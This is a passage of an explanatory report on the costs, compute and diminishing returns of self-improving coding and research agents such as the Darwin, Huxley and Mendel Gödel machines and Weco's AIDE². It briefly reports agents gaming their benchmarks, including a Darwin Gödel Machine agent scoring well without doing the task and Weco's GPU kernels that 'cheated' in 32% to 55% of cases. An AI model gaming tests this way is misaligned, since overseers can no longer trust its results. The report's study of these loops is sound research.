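Zhang and colleagues do not divide the DGM's $22,000 between editing and testing, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost $350, or nearly $6 per attempt. Testing all 80 new agents on 60 tasks each would have cost $28,000, more than the whole run.

The actual run was cheaper because the program stopped testing bad agents early:

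- All 80 agents attempted 10 tasks, at a total cost of about $4,700.
- About half of them, or 41, could still edit code. Another 50 tasks for each of these comes to about $12,000.
- A few of the best agents attempted 140 more tasks, at about $800 per agent.

The first two items come to about $16,600, or three-quarters of the bill. The edits were probably cheap. A self-edit is much like a SWE-bench task, and if each one also cost $6, all 80 would come to less than $500. These sums are approximate, because the better agents used more tokens per task and an agent that crashes at once uses hardly any, but editing is unlikely to have been the main expense.

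Early rejection saved a lot of money. Testing every agent on all 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000. Early rejection also helps explain why the fixed-editor and no-archive variants cost less than half as much as the full system. Only about a third of their new agents could still edit code, so the program stopped testing most of them after 10 tasks.

Later systems reduced costs further by running fewer tests. In the reconstruction above, the DGM made at least 2,800 task attempts, while the Huxley and Mendel runs in the table made 200 each. With so few tests, any single agent's score is very noisy, which is one reason to pool results across an agent's descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* takes the idea of limited testing further by scoring code edits before running them.

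Zhang and colleagues defend the DGM's $22,000 cost by comparing it with the salaries of the engineers who build leading coding agents by hand. That comparison is reasonable for a company, but for judging who could run such a loop, it matters more that $22,000 is an ordinary research expense. A university group, a small start-up or a criminal gang could afford it.

### Testing an agent while it works

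The DGM improves an agent before anyone uses it. An agent can also try to improve during ordinary work, and there too most of the cost goes to testing. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, a separate group from the DGM's, measured this in a paper from November. They gave agents a stream of tasks and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. They call the tokens spent on self-improvement the "RSI tax" and compare them with the tokens spent on the tasks themselves:

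tax rate = tokens spent on improvement / tokens spent on tasks

The tax includes failed attempts at improvement. At a rate of 100%, the agent spends as much on improving itself as on its work.

The researchers ran six methods with each of two base models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, on each of two streams of tasks. The models' weights stayed fixed. One stream had 105 tasks from seven software projects, and agents lost what they had learned when they moved to the next project. The other had the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and agents kept what they learned throughout. The table below gives each method's average accuracy and total tokens across the four combinations of model and stream.

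| Method | What it changes | Mean accuracy | Total tokens (millions) | Verification's share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 54.5% | 932 | no tax |
| ReasoningBank | Stored memories of past tasks | 53.6% | 996 | 0% |
| EvoSkill | A library of reusable skills | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | The scaffold, with limits on benchmark-specific edits | 54.9% | 2,727 | 93.6% |
| Meta-Harness | The scaffold's control code | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
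| Simple Reflection with Notes | One short note | 59.2% | 951 | 0% |

Simple Reflection with Notes is the researchers' own baseline. After every four tasks, the model reads excerpts from its recent failures and rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it sees during later tasks. The method does not test whether the note helps. It had the highest accuracy in three settings and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. On average, it used 65.6% fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2% fewer than RRSI and 71.0% fewer than EvoSkill. These figures average the savings in each setting, so they differ slightly from savings calculated from the table's totals. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, it scored 4.7 points higher and used 3.6% more tokens.

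For EvoSkill, RRSI and Meta-Harness, the tax rate ranged from 109% to 393%. Verification uses many tokens because the agent has to redo old tasks with each candidate change, and often with the existing version too. In the Terminal-Bench stream with DeepSeek, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skill sets it already had, compared with 182 million for the 89 new tasks.

Some of this testing could not have led to any change. At one point Meta-Harness had a scaffold that solved every task in its test set, yet it used about 600,000 tokens testing a replacement that it could accept only with a higher score. More than half of Meta-Harness's overhead went to candidates that no later task used, compared with about a quarter of RRSI's.

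The safer conclusion from the study is that the expensive self-improvement methods had no visible advantage here, not that they are worse than simpler ones. Zhang, Li and Wang adapted the methods to a stream of tasks, and some of the waste comes from that adaptation. The original EvoSkill uses a fixed test set and does not keep retesting old skills as the tasks change, and the original Meta-Harness lacks the strict acceptance rule. The accuracy differences are also small. In the Terminal-Bench stream with DeepSeek, the note-taking agent beat Meta-Harness by 70 tasks to 69, and the researchers did not repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

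Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost in dollars. About 98% of the tax for EvoSkill and Meta-Harness was input, the text that the model read. Providers often charge less for input than for output, and even less for input they have recently processed. Using 70% fewer tokens may therefore cut the dollar cost by less than 70%.

The streams were also short, which gave an improvement few tasks in which to save the tokens spent on it. In the Terminal-Bench stream with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness finished the 89 tasks with 30 million fewer tokens than the note-taking agent, but spent 578 million on improvement. If that saving continued and the search stopped, Meta-Harness would recover those tokens after about 1,700 tasks. That is far too many tasks for a single project but very few for a scaffold that thousands of people download. Someone who wants a better agent for one job should probably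 have it take notes, while a group that plans to share or reuse its scaffold can justify a search that uses many more tokens.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Dollar figures depend on what a provider chooses to charge. The Mendel Gödel Machine allows a more direct comparison with frontier-scale compute, because Liu and colleagues report the hardware and the time. Eight chips for 96.11 hours is about 769 chip-hours. An H100 can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI work, so the run used at most

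769 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second ≈ 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

If renting an H100 costs $2 to $3 an hour, the SWE-bench run would cost $1,500 to $2,300. The Polyglot run took 321 chip-hours, or at most about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. An outside estimate for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, is about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly 180,000 times as much as the SWE-bench run.

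The true amount of computing was probably much lower than this ceiling, because chips often sit idle while an agent waits for a program to compile or a test suite to finish. The run consisted of 224 operations, counting both task attempts and self-edits. Suppose each one processed 5 million tokens, roughly what an agent with DeepSeek used per software-project task in the study by Zhang, Li and Wang. At 2 FLOP per token for each of the Qwen model's 3 billion active parameters, the total is

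224 × 5 million × 2 × 3 billion ≈ 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP

This estimate is about 400 times lower than the ceiling. It leaves out the extra computation needed for very long inputs, so the real figure is probably between the two. Nobody outside Anthropic can make the same calculation for the DGM, because Anthropic does not publish the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On either figure, these experiments are far below frontier scale. But their low cost depends on cheap tests. A SWE-bench attempt costs a few dollars, and a program can mark the answer. A loop meant to make an agent better at AI research might need to test it on whole research projects. If each test used $1,000 of inference, the DGM's 2,800 attempts would cost $2.8 million. At $10,000 per test, they would cost $28 million. Small teams could not afford that, even if they never trained a model. A better search might need far fewer tests,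 as the Mendel run did, but long tests would still favour organisations with a lot of inference compute.

### The training compute that somebody else paid for

All these figures cover only spending after someone else had trained the base model. The DGM's bill includes a small share of Claude's training cost, to the extent that Anthropic recovers that cost through its prices. Liu and colleagues downloaded Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and paid nothing for its training.

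The standard rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives an idea of how much they inherited. With 3 billion active parameters, every trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If the model's developer, Alibaba's Qwen team, used 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model, then

6 × 3 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The inherited compute would then be about 200 times the upper bound for the self-improvement run, but about 1/900 of the estimate for Grok 4. This figure leaves out compute for the team's research experiments, any later reinforcement learning, and any larger models that helped produce the training data.

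Whether to count this inherited compute depends on the claim being assessed. None of these loops produced its own base model, which supports the argument that self-improvement ultimately rests on large training runs. If developers stopped releasing better base models, people who only edit scaffolds would have to get all further progress from the models they already had. The cost estimates above don't show how much progress that would allow.

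The inherited compute hardly affects who can start a self-improvement loop today, because the developer has already used it. The developer's control over access does affect this. Anthropic can refuse to serve a customer who runs a self-modifying agent on Claude, and a regulator could require it to. Nobody can withdraw access from a group that has already downloaded Qwen's weights and has eight chips to run them on.

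## Do the gains compound or level off?

A group with downloaded weights and eight chips can start a self-improvement loop. How far the loop goes depends on whether each improved agent is also better at making the next improvement. If it isn't, the loop is ordinary search rather than recursive self-improvement.

### What compounding would look like

Suppose the first round adds 10 points to an agent's score and the feedback ratio stays at 0.7, so each gain is 70% of the last. The gains are then 10, 7, 4.9, 3.4 and so on, and their total approaches

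10 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 33 points

The first five rounds add almost 28 of those points. With a ratio of 1, every round adds 10 points, so ten rounds add 100. With a ratio of 1.1, ten rounds add about 159, and each round adds more than the last.

The ratio of each round's gain to the previous one depends on how fast the editor's skill grows and how fast the remaining improvements get harder to find. Suppose each new agent is 20% more productive as an editor, but the easy improvements run out, so the same skill yields 40% less each round. The ratio is then 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. The agent gets better at improving itself, but its gains still shrink by 28% each round. For gains to compound, the agent's skill has to grow faster than the problem gets harder.

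Benchmark scores make the ratio hard to interpret because they stop at 100%. An agent that starts at 80% cannot gain 33 points. The distortion also appears well below the maximum. Suppose every round raises an agent's ability by the same amount, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, as they often do when tasks vary in difficulty. The scores might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The gains are then 15, 23, 23 and 15 points, so the apparent ratio falls from 1.5 to 1 to 0.65 while the true ratio stays at 1. A loop can therefore seem to speed up and then slow down only because of where its scores fall on the scale.

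A better test is to give the old agent and the new agent the same code to improve, with the same budget, and see which does better. The fixed-editor variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine came close to this test, but few projects try it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 self-improvement systems and found that the part that proposes improvements is almost always a fixed program.

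### Twelve runs on a small scaffold

Most self-improvement results so far come from one or a few runs, which makes it hard to tell a trend from luck. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He ran each method twelve times in each setting and scored the final agents on tasks not used in the search.

The starting scaffold was a short prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. Each run first tried 96 edits on 16 tasks and used the results to fit a simple formula that predicts an edit's value from the parent scaffold's score and the text of the edit. At each of 24 further steps, the program scored eight proposed edits with the formula and tested only the most promising. The two benchmarks were Polyglot and HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems.

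| Model and benchmark | Starting scaffold | Best of the first 96 edits | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 28.4% |

The average gains are all between 4 and 8 points, far below the 30 or more that the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent reported. With Claude, the best of the first 96 edits already gave about two-thirds of the gain on HumanEval+ and two-fifths on Polyglot. None of those edits was more than two generations from the starting scaffold.

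On HumanEval+, it isn't clear that the later steps helped Claude. The final agent beat the best early edit by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.7. On Polyglot the difference was 4.6 points, but some of that may come from better selection of the final agent. The program chose the best early edit using only 16 tasks and the final agent using 64, so its early choice was more likely to be a weaker edit that had scored well by chance.

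The researchers also tried the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, with the same number of tests. It reached 86.5% and 64.0% with Claude, very close to their own method, although it tested many more edited agents and chose them quite differently. This suggests that such a small scaffold had limited room for improvement. But 24 steps is a short search, and the instruction for proposing edits appears to have stayed the same throughout, so improvements to the scaffold had little chance to make it better at proposing edits. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about recursion, though it is good evidence about how much scaffold edits can add.

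### Weco's research agent

Weco AI, which develops research agents, has tested recursion more directly with AIDE², a system it announced in July. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) called the result "the first real evidence" of self-improving AI. Weco AI's own paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious. The system has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on research tasks, such as training a machine-learning model or finding better heuristics for a combinatorial puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code.

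The outer agent was Weco's production system, which people had spent two years engineering, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7. The first inner agent was a related but stripped-down system that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as an agent changing its own code, but throughout the main run the outer agent stayed the same and repeatedly rewrote a weaker agent with a similar design.

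The researchers took more care over scoring than most. While the inner agent works on a task, it sees a public score. When it finishes, the program scores the solution on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all tasks, and the outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Every agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, covering both tokens and running code, so a rewrite cannot get a better grade by spending more. Using private scores made a difference, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

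Over eight days without human intervention, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the program accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the production agent's 0.749. In two other complete runs, the program accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced the main run. Higher scores are better on all four, but their scales differ.

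| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

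The improvements are real and carry over to new tasks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any task used in the search. Most of the gain came early. The agent from step 47 had essentially all of it on three of the four benchmarks and about 70% on ALE-Bench. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came in the first 47 steps, and the other two came in the remaining 52.

Weco also ran what it calls the ignition test, which compares how well two agents improve code. The agent from step 47 took over the outer loop and tried to improve a copy of itself for 50 steps, while the production agent tried to improve the same code. Each did this three times. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The step-47 agent got near its final level in about 20 steps and the production agent in about 40, which might mean that the step-47 agent improves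 code faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and say that more runs, with a full evaluation of every final agent, would be prohibitively expensive.

*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) reports that Weco placed this result on its own four-level scale. At level 0, an AI can run the loop, but people improve the agent faster. At level 1, the loop is a better use of money than human research. At level 2, the improved agent is also better at making improvements, and at level 3, progress keeps accelerating on a constant budget. Weco claims only level 1, and even that claim depends on how one counts the two years of human work, because the product of that work wrote all seven accepted rewrites.

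*Hyperagents* makes the stronger claim that its system was improving its own ability to improve. Agents in that system can also edit the procedure that produces their edits. When the researchers read the resulting code, they found new mechanisms for self-improvement that nobody had requested. But code that looks like a better way to improve an agent may not lead to larger gains, so reading it cannot show whether the feedback ratio reached 1.

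### Why scaffold loops slow down

The base model does not change. A new scaffold can help the model use its abilities, for example by showing it the right file at the right moment, but once the scaffold does this well, there is less left for the next edit to improve.

Scaffolds also have a limited number of defects, and an agent can gain from fixing each one only once. Weco's starting agent put the full history of a run into its prompts, which sometimes grew past the model's limit and ended 53 of its benchmark runs early. The agent from step 85 used a short summary instead, and on two benchmarks its prompts were about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's.

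A simple model from Liu and colleagues illustrates this kind of slowdown. They represent an agent as a string of ones and zeros, each standing for a design choice, and measure progress by how many choices still differ from those of an ideal agent. In an invented example, an agent has 20 such choices, 10 of them wrong. An edit that flips one choice at random helps half the time. When only two wrong choices remain, it helps one time in ten. Progress slows by a factor of five even though the editor is just as good. A better editor would target wrong choices instead of guessing, but it would still run out of things to fix. In real scaffolds, an edit can create new possibilities for improvement as well as use up old ones.

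Adding to a scaffold can also make each run more expensive. Tan and colleagues point out that the model must reread any extra instructions and tool descriptions every time it runs. A scaffold that keeps growing therefore leaves less and less space and money for the task itself.

Noisy tests become a bigger problem as the gains get smaller. Weco's seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by about 0.011 each on average, while Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. A loop that keeps the best score will sometimes keep a rewrite that scored well only by chance, and every later rewrite then builds on it. More testing reduces this risk, but verification is already the largest use of resources in many of these loops.

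Some edits help only on the benchmarks used to choose them. RRSI is a self-improvement loop that limits the size of each edit and uses a critic to look for changes tailored to particular tests. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that, on benchmarks not used to choose edits, RRSI scored up to 4.3 points higher than a loop without these limits. Part of the progress measured in an unrestricted loop can therefore disappear on other work.

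An agent may also score well without doing the task, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers reported a case of this in their own system. Weco checked for it with GPU kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic in AI models. It counted a kernel as a cheat if it looked faster in isolation but lost more than half of that speedup, or crashed, inside a real training program. The starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases and the agent from step 85 in 32%. The drop is encouraging because nothing in the search directly rewarded it. However, the production agent cheated in 39%, only three more cases than the agent from step 85.

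Some loops gain much more than a few points. ELITE, the method in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), generates several edits to the same agent, inspects their code and merges the compatible ones, without using task scores to choose. According to Huxiu, it raised an agent from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7% and 88.3% in the same comparison. These three very different methods finished within three points of one another, as one would expect if they had all found most of what a scaffold could add.

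Theory doesn't settle whether the gains compound or level off. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) proves limits on how an agent can certify that it has fully learned a task, but says these results put no ceiling on practical improvement.

### Self-improvement with losses

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects something similar when AI systems help build whole new models. He says the usual story of recursive self-improvement assumes that models can keep producing better models, that each new model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process loses no efficiency as it runs. He accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions. He argues that as developers add agents and compute, more of the effort goes into repetition and waste.

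One source of friction is that automated research is too narrow. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's error on a test set, but a lower error does not always make the model more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from optimising one number. He estimates that the last 1% to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one. Agents that make quick early progress may therefore have done only a small part of the job.

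Lambert also relies on the "complexity brake", an idea from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. As evidence, he quotes the claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900, but this is weak evidence about software that can test thousands of ideas a day. The argument about narrowness is better, and AIDE² fits it fairly well. Its agents improved on unfamiliar research tasks, but each of those tasks had a single number to optimise.

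Lambert expects progress to look more linear than exponential. A linear trend has a feedback ratio of 1, so it still eventually passes any fixed level of dangerous ability that is possible. He expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

Other researchers disagree about how long the obstacles will last. Jeff Clune, who helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Der Spiegel (2026) that solutions to all of them already exist and only need refinement. He compared self-improving AI with image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were poor. This comparison may not support the case for self-improvement with little compute, because image generators improved partly through larger models and much more training compute. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told the magazine that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans.

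### Restarting a stalled loop

A better base model can restart a loop that has levelled off. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, the search raised GPT-4o's Polyglot score from 22.0% to 28.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.4% with the unedited scaffold, and the search then added almost 8 points. Changing the model raised the score by over five times as much as the search did with GPT-4o. On HumanEval+, where both models started above 80%, changing the model added only about 1 point.

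A restart doesn't always bring new gains from the scaffold. When Srikanth and colleagues put Claude Fable 5 into the improved agent from step 85, its MLE-Bench score was within the margin of error of its score in the starting agent. On ALE-Bench, improving the scaffold helped more than using a better model. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the improved agent at $20 per run, while Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting agent. How much a new model gains from a loop seems to depend on which of its weaknesses a scaffold can still make up for.

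In these experiments, the better model came from a company outside the loop, so the restart was not recursive. A small group that only edits scaffolds would improve sharply with each new model release, then make smaller gains from its own edits.

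## How capable must the underlying model be to start a loop?

When a small group runs an agent that edits its own scaffold, the base model usually both attempts the test tasks and writes the edits. A model can be decent at the tasks and still write edits that nearly always make the agent worse, in which case the agent won't improve however long the loop runs.

### Why there is a threshold

A loop can tolerate bad edits, because testing discards them. What counts is the share of proposed edits that help. If one edit in 20 helps, the loop has to test 20 on average to find it, so

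cost per useful edit = cost of one test / share of edits that help

Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350 in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. At that price, finding a useful edit costs $1,400 on average if 25% of edits help, $7,000 if 5% do, and $350,000 if only one in 1,000 does. As the share approaches zero, the cost grows without limit.

Noisy tests make matters worse for weak models. For example, a test might pass 80% of the edits that help and, by luck, 10% of those that don't.

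| Share of edits that help | Cost per useful edit, if tests were perfect | Accepted edits that really help, with the noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,400 | 73% |
| 5% | $7,000 | 30% |
| 1% | $35,000 | 7% |

In the bottom row, 93% of the accepted edits are mistakes, and later edits build on them. A group with such a model would need more and longer tests. Otherwise, its agent could get steadily worse while appearing to improve.

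Few projects measure this share. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it was at most about 50%, because the rest of the new agents could no longer edit code. Weco accepted seven of 99 rewrites, but that is only a rough estimate of the share, since some of the rejected rewrites may have helped a little.

A model that can start a loop may still be unable to keep it going. Suppose the share of attempted edits that are useful halves after each useful edit, because the easiest defects are fixed first. With $22,000, roughly the cost of one Darwin Gödel Machine run, a group gets four useful edits if its model's share starts at 25% and two if it starts at 5%. In both cases the loop stalls unless each edit also makes the system better at finding the next one.

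A loop therefore has two thresholds. A model passes the starting threshold when its useful edits are common enough for it to find some within the available budget. It passes the sustaining threshold when each round makes the next one productive enough that the gains don't fade. Scaffold edits alone probably can't sustain the gains for long, so the system eventually has to produce a better base model, which requires AI research, not just repairs to an agent's tools.

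### GPT-4 and weaker models in 2023

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) provided early evidence of how capable a model must be to start a loop. Its programs improved with GPT-4 but got worse with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues ran the parity puzzles 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only three runs (12%) gained 3% or more.

GPT-3.5 failed even though it proposed reasonable search methods, including genetic algorithms. Its code for them was too simple or wrong. Some of its strategies did little harm to a short puzzle solution but a lot of harm to the longer improver program. For example, one strategy replaced random strings in each line with a small probability, which can damage many more lines in a long program.

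The loop could also get stuck. When nearly every proposed change made the improver worse, the best-scoring candidate was sometimes a faulty program that returned whatever code it received. Once the loop accepted such a program, all later rounds returned their input unchanged. Mixtral declined more slowly, partly because it mostly made small, harmless changes such as rewording prompts and improving documentation.

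Skill at the underlying task did not predict which model could improve itself. GPT-3.5 could not, yet with the hand-written improver it scored higher on the puzzles than GPT-4, at 65% against 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious solutions, which often ran out of time.

The researchers thought STOP was unlikely to work consistently with any open model then available. They added that a stronger scaffold and a larger budget might in principle make up for a weaker model. Small open-weight models have become much better at code in the three years since.

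### The Mendel Gödel Machine

The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, is a good test of how much has changed, because an open-weight model with about 3 billion active parameters both wrote the edits and attempted the tasks. The system takes its search rule from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but Liu and colleagues changed the information the model sees before it writes an edit.

In the Darwin and Huxley machines, the model sees one failed attempt at one task. A single failure is hard to interpret, since the agent may have a general weakness or may just have met an odd task. The Mendel machine keeps this kind of edit but adds two others, both of which use logs from tests that the loop has already run:

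- The model compares one agent's attempts at two different tasks, at least one of which failed, and looks for a weakness that explains both. The researchers call this reaction-norm mutation, after a term in biology for how one genotype behaves in different environments.
- The model compares two agents from different lines of descent that attempted the same task. If one succeeded, the model works out what it did differently and rewrites the other agent to do something similar. This is cross-lineage hybridization. No code passes from one agent to the other.

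When all three kinds of edit are possible, the program chooses each of the two comparison edits 45% of the time and the single-failure edit 10% of the time.

In one case, two early agents failed a programming exercise about queens attacking each other on a chessboard. A descendant of one of them solved it after learning to match exactly the function names, values and error messages that the tests expected. The model later compared a successful agent from that line with a failing one from another line, and the agent it then rewrote also solved the exercise.

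The simple model from Liu and colleagues, in which an agent is a string of right and wrong design choices, shows how much comparison could matter. Suppose there are 100 choices, each task depends on five of them, and a single wrong choice made the agent fail. A model that knows only about this failure has five candidates, so it picks the right one 20% of the time. If the same wrong choice also caused a failure on a second task, the candidates shrink to the choices that both tasks depend on. On average there are

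1 + (4 × 4) / 99 ≈ 1.16

of these, and the model picks the right one at least 86% of the time. If it also repairs whatever it correctly identifies, the cost per useful edit at $350 a test falls from $1,750 to about $410, with no change of model. This assumes that the two failures really do share a cause and that the model can tell which choices each task depends on. The researchers are more modest in their own simulations, where comparison at most doubles the chance of a successful repair. Even so, the starting threshold depends on what a loop shows its model as well as on the model itself.

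### What it gained

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran the search twice, once on about 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks and once on about 60 Polyglot tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had the same starting agents and budget. The researchers then tested the finished scaffolds, without further changes, on other benchmarks and with two open-weight DeepSeek models.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Huxley | Mendel |
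|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, Qwen | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen (scaffold from Polyglot) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Qwen (scaffold from Polyglot) | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash (scaffold from Qwen) | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro (scaffold from Qwen) | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

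The Polyglot gain is the most convincing. The Mendel agent solved 210 of the full benchmark's 225 tasks (93.3%), so its score, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's, did not drop outside the search tasks. It also did well in all six programming languages. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained six tasks and led the Huxley machine by three.

The transfer results show the same pattern, but the samples are small. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger codebases, the Mendel scaffold solved 16 of 60 tasks and the starting scaffold solved 10. The 30-point gain with DeepSeek V4 Pro began from an oddly low score, since a much smaller Qwen model did far better in the same starting scaffold. The researchers ran the DeepSeek models with reasoning mode off and the Qwen model with it on, so the Mendel scaffold may partly have made up for the lack of reasoning mode.

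It's less clear how much comparing failures across tasks contributed. When Liu and colleagues removed cross-lineage hybridization, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6%. That is below the Huxley machine's 77.9%, even though the reduced system could still compare failures across tasks, which the Huxley machine could not do. The comparisons might do harm without hybridization, but the likelier explanation is that scores vary by several points from run to run. The researchers acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs and one budget.

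The paper also warns that the public tasks may overlap with the models' training data. Overlap would affect the absolute scores more than the gains, because the same model attempted the tasks before and after the search. The method also does little in the first few rounds, because the archive does not yet hold enough failures to compare.

### Is diagnosis the hard part?

Liu and colleagues repeated the SWE-bench search with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has more than twice as many total parameters and was specially trained for coding. Even so, the Mendel machine raised its score only from 33.3% to 41.7%.

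They blame weak diagnosis. Writing the edit is a coding task, but the model first has to read a long log and work out why the agent failed, which takes general reasoning. Qwen3-Coder-Next trails the other model by 11.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 20.5 points on a mathematics contest. STOP fits this explanation only partly, because GPT-3.5 seemed to have adequate ideas but failed to carry them out.

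The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Qwen3-Coder-Next gained five tasks and the smaller model gained six, so the two differed mainly in their starting scores, 33.3% and 68.3%. The weaker model arguably should have gained more, because it had more failures to fix. But each model both edited the scaffold and attempted the tasks, so a low final score could reflect bad edits or a model that solves fewer tasks with any scaffold. A cleaner test would have the smaller model edit the scaffold while Qwen3-Coder-Next attempts the tasks, and then swap their roles.

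The search found some improvement even with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which may be the more useful fact for judging the starting threshold. The evidence is thin, though, because a gain of five tasks in one run could be partly luck.

### Research takes more than coding

Improving a scaffold against a test suite is a narrow job with a clear score, and the best closed models have become very good at such jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

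These figures, which Anthropic reports for its own products, show a model running the basic experimental cycle (change the code, run it, time it, try again) far better than a year earlier. But a 52x speed-up on a small training program doesn't make AI research 52 times faster. Anthropic also sets the goal and the measure of success in advance, and it reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals for itself.

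In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it should expect. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra money for GPUs, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

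The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People patched one bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen.

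The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned to spend about 40 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five. The tables agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which the paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

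More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Better criticism might not have helped either. The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and these AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a powerful training signal for better research. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

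Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. To check whether the result depended on the model or scaffold, the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

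### Does a sustained loop need research judgement?

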